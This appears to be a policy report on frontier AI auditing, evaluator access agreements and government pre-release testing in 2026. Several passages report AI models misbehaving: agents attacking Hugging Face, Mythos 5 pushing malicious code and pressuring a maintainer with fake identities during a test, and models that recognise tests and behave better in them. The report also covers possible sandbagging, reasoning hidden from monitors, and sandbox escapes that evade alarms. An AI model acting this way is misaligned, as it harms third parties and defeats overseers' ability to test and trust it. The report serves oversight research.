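Even a well-run audit can support only limited conclusions, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers which ones. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

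| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a company-wide view of risk | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

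On this scale, no audit of an AI developer could yet rule out a deception like Volkswagen's. That is a good reason to state the level in every report, because readers could otherwise take "independently audited" to mean that the auditor had ruled out such a deception.

The paper also proposes that each audit finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days. It recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as a board has done for American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious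 candidates for the new auditing work but would also have to follow the tighter rules.

### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 that called on the industry to slow its progress. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that he also used the essay to commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment on 12 September. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, voiced support.

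*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Such delays are normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit if they learned of them before they were fixed, but delaying a finding about bad management mostly protects the company.

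On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Its formal title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
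3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and, as the National Law Review points out, puts no agency in charge. It does not define an independent auditor, require anyone to publish audit results, or specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

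The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke a public promise, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord. The commission would first have to show that the company had broken the promise, which is difficult when the promise uses terms as vague as "robust" and "independent".

The accord also requires much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A company must work with an outside evaluator but need not give it employee-level access, so it could honour the accord and still break the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has done roughly this. He notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its programme but did not mention Altman's commitment.

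### What the evaluators received

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

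Six METR employees have company computers and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

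Other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes another partnership, in which Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says elsewhere that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Even if Accenture's staff are honest, an investment of that size gives the firm a large stake in good relations with the company it is evaluating.

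OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which specialises in the inner workings of models, will help debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

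| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
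| Power over publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage in July. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody with authority over the company will see them, but the public and the state will not. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and plans to list publicly which of its access requests OpenAI approved or refused. It also says it does not have "employee-level" access.

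Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Under another term, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI against gossip, but a manager's candid admission may never reach the public.

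NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the main objections to the program. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

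Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also criticised the assessment in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article's strongest evidence is a footnote in which OpenAI states that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. METR can still set its own priorities within the agreed limits. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought the limits on its access might leave it unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour.

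An inconclusive report could be useful if readers understood why it was inconclusive. But a company might cite it as proof that outsiders looked and found nothing.

### Six people and a great many transcripts

Full access would raise a different problem, because employees of a large AI company produce and read a great deal of material. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

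In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, each investigator had about 72 transcripts for every day on site. After that attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. At about 72 transcripts a day each, six evaluators would need more than 300 working days to read them all.

Nobody would read all the material by hand. The Hugging Face investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators therefore have to choose what to read themselves, and they choose better if employees can tell them where to look.

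### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October he, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the true reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said that Balesni had removed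 sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI disputed this, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because it keeps employment matters private.

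Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their version. The accounts may not conflict much, because an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful around METR. The agreement with Apollo, announced five weeks later, gives them another reason, because OpenAI will learn of any conversation it has not already approved.

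### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some people who report dangers, but it gives evaluators and their sources little protection. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act covers employees but not contractors or evaluation providers. If a developer punished an outside evaluator for speaking to the attorney general, for example by ending its access, the evaluator would have no retaliation claim under the Act and could rely only on its contract.

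Employees have protection if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Because METR is none of these, an OpenAI employee who reports a concern to METR appears to have weaker protection than one who reports it to the state.

The content of a report also matters. Any employee can report a violation of the Act, and employees whose jobs cover critical safety incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as defined in the Act. A warning that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor might not qualify, even though many researchers regard monitoring as one of the best ways to prevent such a catastrophe. If employees do bring a case, the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the main deterrent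 for companies of this size is a lawsuit for damages.

A simple amendment could extend the protection to evaluators and to employees who speak to an evaluator the company has admitted. Companies could reasonably ask that it cover only safety matters, so that employees could not claim whistleblower protection for handing over trade secrets.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic's leaders compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work for long periods inside the largest banks. The comparison fits in terms of access, but examiners work for the government and can demand any record they need, and their agencies can issue orders, impose fines and remove managers. METR's evaluators work inside a company at its invitation and have no such powers.

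The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that even those powers may not be enough. The Federal Reserve later published a critical review of its own supervision of the bank. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Supervisors had identified many weaknesses in its risk management, but 31 of their findings were still open when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

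The bank did not fix most of the problems, and in one case it changed the assumptions behind its own measurements so that the risk looked smaller. The supervisors had rated the bank's management of its cash as satisfactory despite their own findings. They responded slowly and were still preparing an informal agreement with the bank when it failed. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

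The review blamed the bank's managers and board first, but it also found that supervisors had not grasped how serious the problems were. When supervisors did see a problem, they did not make the bank fix it quickly enough. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In terms of the six questions, the supervisors could see the problems and compel a response, but they lacked the will to use that power and then ran out of time.

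One bank's collapse shows that a bank can be dangerous even when resident examiners have access and issue a long list of findings. It does not show that resident supervision fails in general, because few people hear about the mistakes that examiners persuade banks to correct. METR has this kind of access but none of the examiners' legal powers.

METR also has the right to publish, which the bank's examiners lacked. American law keeps most supervisory findings confidential, partly to avoid causing bank runs, so depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know about the 31 findings. An evaluator who can publish may influence investors, customers and regulators who would otherwise know nothing about the problems. Redaction rules therefore matter more for AI evaluators than for bank examiners, because publicity is the main pressure the evaluators can apply.

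### How a law could require audits

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework is only the developer's own account of what it does, but an audit can check whether that account is true.

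California has twice come close to a general audit requirement. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required an audit every year, and an early draft of SB 53 also included a requirement. The idea has since found support within the industry. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Some proposals in Congress would also combine internal controls with outside verification, the Cato Institute notes, and the accord suggests that its steps might one day become law.

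The details decide how much such a law would achieve. The table compares four designs, including bank supervision.

| Design | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The developer | Unredacted records needed for the audit | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general can sue over violations |
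| White House accord | The developer | Left open | Left open | A board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*'s proposal | The developer, under standard terms that discourage shopping for a lenient auditor | Left open, with a call for alternatives to payment by the developer | Model internals, training, use of computing power, governance records and staff | The board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full report |
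| Federal bank supervision | The government | The government, which charges large banks fees | Any record the examiners request | Warnings, orders, fines or the removal of managers |

SB 1047 would have required an audit but let the developer choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Its advantage was that the audit report would have gone to an official who could sue. The accord also lets the developer choose the auditor, but the report goes no further than the board. None of the three AI designs would let the checker stop a release or a training run, a power that Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to have.

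### Voluntary or compulsory

Supporters of voluntary audits argue that nobody yet knows how to audit AI companies well. The Cato Institute likes the accord because companies can choose their own auditors without a government licence, and because a licensing system could settle too early on one method. METR said its voluntary pilot with four companies involved more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations, and Anthropic's terms in October went further. If a law had made the best practice of 2025 the standard, companies might have stopped there.

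A mandate could also become a formality, as some of New York's bias audits did. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so if the law suddenly required evaluations, unqualified organisations would do many of them. Some critics suspect Anthropic in particular of favouring strict rules to entrench its position, since a large company can afford audits more easily than a new rival.

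Companies worry about secrecy as well. An evaluator that works with several rivals holds information each wants about the others, and it is a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Secure rooms and limits on what evaluators can take away address this worry better than a general right to refuse access.

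The main argument for mandatory audits is that companies can avoid voluntary ones. Any company could leave METR's pilot without announcing it. Altman promised employee-level access, but two months later OpenAI offered narrower access and faced no legal consequence. A new developer, or one with poor safety practices, could avoid audits altogether by signing no agreement. The companies with the most to hide are also the least likely to volunteer, much like the New York employers that paid for audits and then declined to post them.

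Competition also discourages companies from letting outside evaluators publish their findings, because a company that does so alone bears any embarrassment while its rivals look better. When every developer faces the same audit on the same terms, bad findings are easier to compare and less damaging to admit. METR avoided such comparisons in its pilot, partly to keep the companies willing to take part. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not have to give up comparisons to gain access.

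The two sides disagree less about how to audit than about the terms on which evaluators get access, and a statute can treat these separately. It could let evaluators decide how to test a model while preventing the developer from deciding whether an audit happens, who conducts it, or whether the public learns that something is missing from the report. It would also need to require someone to respond to a finding by a deadline. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had every right of entry but had no deadline for acting on what they found.

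## Government testing of AI models before release in the United States and Britain

METR and other private evaluators enter AI companies by invitation. Governments also test frontier models, and unlike METR they could give themselves the power to stop a release. In 2026 Britain had skilled testers who could not stop a release, while the American government restricted two releases without publishing the standard it applied.

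### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023, and AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It measures how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how hard the model's safeguards are to get around. It also looks for early signs that models can copy themselves or hide their abilities during tests.

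Developers provide their models voluntarily. AISI attributes their cooperation to the rigour of its work, but they probably have other motives too. Government specialists know things about weapons and hacking that a company cannot easily learn elsewhere, and a refusal might encourage Parliament to make testing compulsory.

A willing developer can give AISI much more access than a customer gets. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI can switch off the filters that stop a public model from helping with attacks, so it can measure what the underlying model can do. But the developer sets the terms, including how much time AISI has.

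AISI publishes trends across the industry and some results for named models, which can appear after the model's release. Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı* reports that AISI's experts spent five months preparing a hacking test, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved in five hours. AISI had tested a pre-release version but published the result two weeks after the model went on general sale.

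### What AISI's findings have changed

A UK government factsheet credits AISI's findings with strengthening developers' safeguards but names no model. The best-documented cases come from the companies' own accounts. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which had led to engineering fixes. The same month, Anthropic described how AISI and its American counterpart had tested the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. One weakness they found led Anthropic to redesign its filter system instead of patching that one fault.

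A tester without legal powers can get a product changed before the public uses it. But the changes were to the safeguards around a model, and developers can make such changes quickly and have their own reasons to want them. There is no well-documented case of a developer abandoning a release because of what AISI found. The companies also chose what to report, and may have left out findings that they ignored. A public list of AISI's findings, with each developer's response, would show how often developers act on them.

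AISI's own measurements suggest that safeguards have improved. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The UK government describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Some of it would have happened without AISI, since developers also test their own filters. AISI's testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

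For years Britain has discussed giving its government legal powers over frontier AI. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the Labour government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In late 2026 AISI showed the Prime Minister its results on GPT-6.2 Astra before publishing them. The day before publication, the Prime Minister said it was time to draw a "clear line" to keep AI under human control. Mynet's report of the statement mentions no bill or new powers for AISI, so it is unclear what the line would mean in law.

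### The American agreements of May 2026

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

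CAISI's agreements with three companies allow officials to test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as they do for Britain's AISI.

CAISI cannot compel a company to do anything either, and its position is less secure than AISI's. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent basis in law. One director, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. He lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Few people know how to test a frontier model without having worked for a frontier developer, so a government that rules out former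 employees of these companies will have trouble finding skilled staff.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. She also doubted CAISI's independence, because the agency describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. She wanted universities and non-profits to test models with public and philanthropic money, and the tests to cover matters such as privacy as well as national security.

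### The June order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Developers of models above a certain threshold, called "covered frontier models", could choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

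The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, which houses CAISI. The order states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The government nevertheless restricted two models within a month.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

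Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model with stronger hacking abilities. Fable 5 had safeguards to limit its use for cyberattacks. On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals.

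The legal basis was the Commerce Department's power over exports. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the country, which is presumably why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Chatbot companies usually do not know who their users are, as was the case with the old University of Chicago network.

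Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Greenberg Traurig, the company understood that officials had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let users find software vulnerabilities. Amazon researchers had reportedly got information from the model about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic called the problem narrow and argued that other models, including one of its own older ones, could have found the same vulnerability. Anthropic had to work out from a short letter what it was supposed to fix, whereas California published its grounds when it suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise could ask for a hearing.

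Late in June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that an export licence was no longer necessary, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In return Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Commitments of this kind don't specify how safe another developer's model has to be.

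### A request to OpenAI

Before the controls on Fable 5 ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved.

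OpenAI had already been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI connected the limits on the release to the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had staged the release at the government's request because the testing process described in the order did not exist yet.

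The administration lifted the limits by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying none was necessary. Legally, this was probably correct. But Altman had told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* questioned how voluntary the arrangement was.

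The request had no legal force that anyone has identified, but OpenAI complied, while saying it did not like releasing models this way. The Commerce Department had just taken the best model of OpenAI's main rival off the market, so OpenAI knew that a harsher step was possible, as on Ayres and Braithwaite's escalation ladder.

### What applies now

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, about when the 60 days ran out. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not released the document, the measures it would use or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House accord that the companies signed later that month puts no agency in charge.

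A developer therefore knows that the government may want up to 30 days with a new model before release, and that the developer may legally refuse. It does not know how good at hacking the model must be to count as covered, what test results would worry officials, or what would happen if it released the model over their objections. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for Anthropic's two models but could presumably impose one on another model.

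### Licensing without criteria

The sharpest criticism came in June from *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by a former White House adviser who had helped write the administration's AI strategy. The essay carries a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's. It argues that the order had in practice created a licensing system, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew how to get a licence. Without a standard, the only safe choice for an official asked to approve a powerful model is to refuse. The essay adds that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of this period, so the government was not using its own testers.

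Both companies had their models back on general sale within three weeks, contrary to the prediction that officials would keep refusing. But the government relented without publishing a standard, so the next developer learned little from either case.

According to the essay, developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Developers also need many real users to find out which safeguards work. The most serious concern the essay raises is that if only a few approved organisations can use the strongest models, they will mostly be ones that are already powerful, including the government.

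The reported reason for the Fable 5 directive also makes a poor general rule. If AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, a government that banned any model with a known bypass would ban all of those systems. Officials needed to say how easy a bypass must be, and how much harm it must make possible, before they will intervene.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the firms that get early access. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

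### The case for caution

The government had good reasons to worry. In May AISI had reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks for hacking tests. It completed one of them in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. AISI estimated that performance on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Six months earlier its estimate had been eight months.

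At that speed, a government that waited for a complete standard would probably be writing it for models that were already obsolete. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but it cannot undo attacks already carried out with it. Preventing some of those attacks is worth a pause of two or three weeks. Even Hyperdimensional calls the security concerns legitimate and blames earlier officials for dismissing them.

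There is also a good argument for keeping the tests secret, since attackers could use a published hacking test and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. This argument doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because the government could publish who decides, how long they have, what kinds of ability count and how to appeal without revealing any tests. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria for classifying AI systems by risk.

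Restricting a model's release does not address the risks of the company's own use of it. Axios reported on 8 July that the limits on GPT-5.6 were over. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents, some running on that model, began the attack on Hugging Face. The government had spent weeks deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, but that decision did not cover OpenAI's internal use.

### A British test that reached real people

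Government testers can make the same mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

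AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the tenth was with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as was normal for such tests. Some instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which had also been a factor at OpenAI. But Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when the task was solvable.

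OpenAI had announced its own incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's began. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, but its general security systems raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI published its account a week later, told the people affected and said it would ask METR for an independent review. It now has to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. Open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

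The incident weakens the case for giving many more outsiders models without safeguards, because every new tester needs a secure place to work. It also complicates California's argument that OpenAI was unusually careless, since AISI, a government body with a good reputation, used a similar set-up, although it stopped its test much sooner after the first alarm than OpenAI did.

### Models that suspect a test

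AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models.

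Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but an AI model can do this without being programmed to. It may notice that the data looks invented or that an obstacle seems designed to tempt it. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

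Suppose evaluators put a model through 1,000 scenarios and it never misbehaves. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of runs to get an upper limit on the true rate of misbehaviour, with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. Now suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and that it always behaves well when it suspects one. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, so the limit for that case is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

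This is a pessimistic assumption, because a model can consider that it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or behave the same way regardless. Evaluators cannot tell from the test results alone whether either happened. Anthropic found in its own audits that awareness of a test influenced a choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does little to estimate whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

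OpenAI's researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in records of real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned the possibility of a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% in real use. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning 61% of the time, while those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

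For an outside evaluator, then, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was not real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence than it used to be. Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem, since a model might deliberately do badly on them. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its 2026 risk report and says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

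Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. In April AISI's researchers built scenarios that none of the models they tried could reliably distinguish from real use (Souly 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This may not last, because OpenAI finds that scenarios that convince one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

They can also read the model's written reasoning, which is how they know about most of these suspicions, but this is becoming less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of AISI's December figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

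| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a weak simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer model codenamed DERWENT) |

The second row counts only the runs in which the model made an attempt. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor, which saw only the model's actions and not its reasoning, caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. AISI did not say who makes DERWENT, so the public cannot ask that developer what it plans to do.

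IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, standardise access for independent evaluators and strengthen safeguards after release. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests by studying what a released model does for real users instead of running another test. OpenAI could measure the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use because it holds the records of its customers' sessions. AISI and CAISI would need such records to check the result or repeat it for another company's models, but they can only request them.

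## The EU AI Office and its powers over general-purpose AI models

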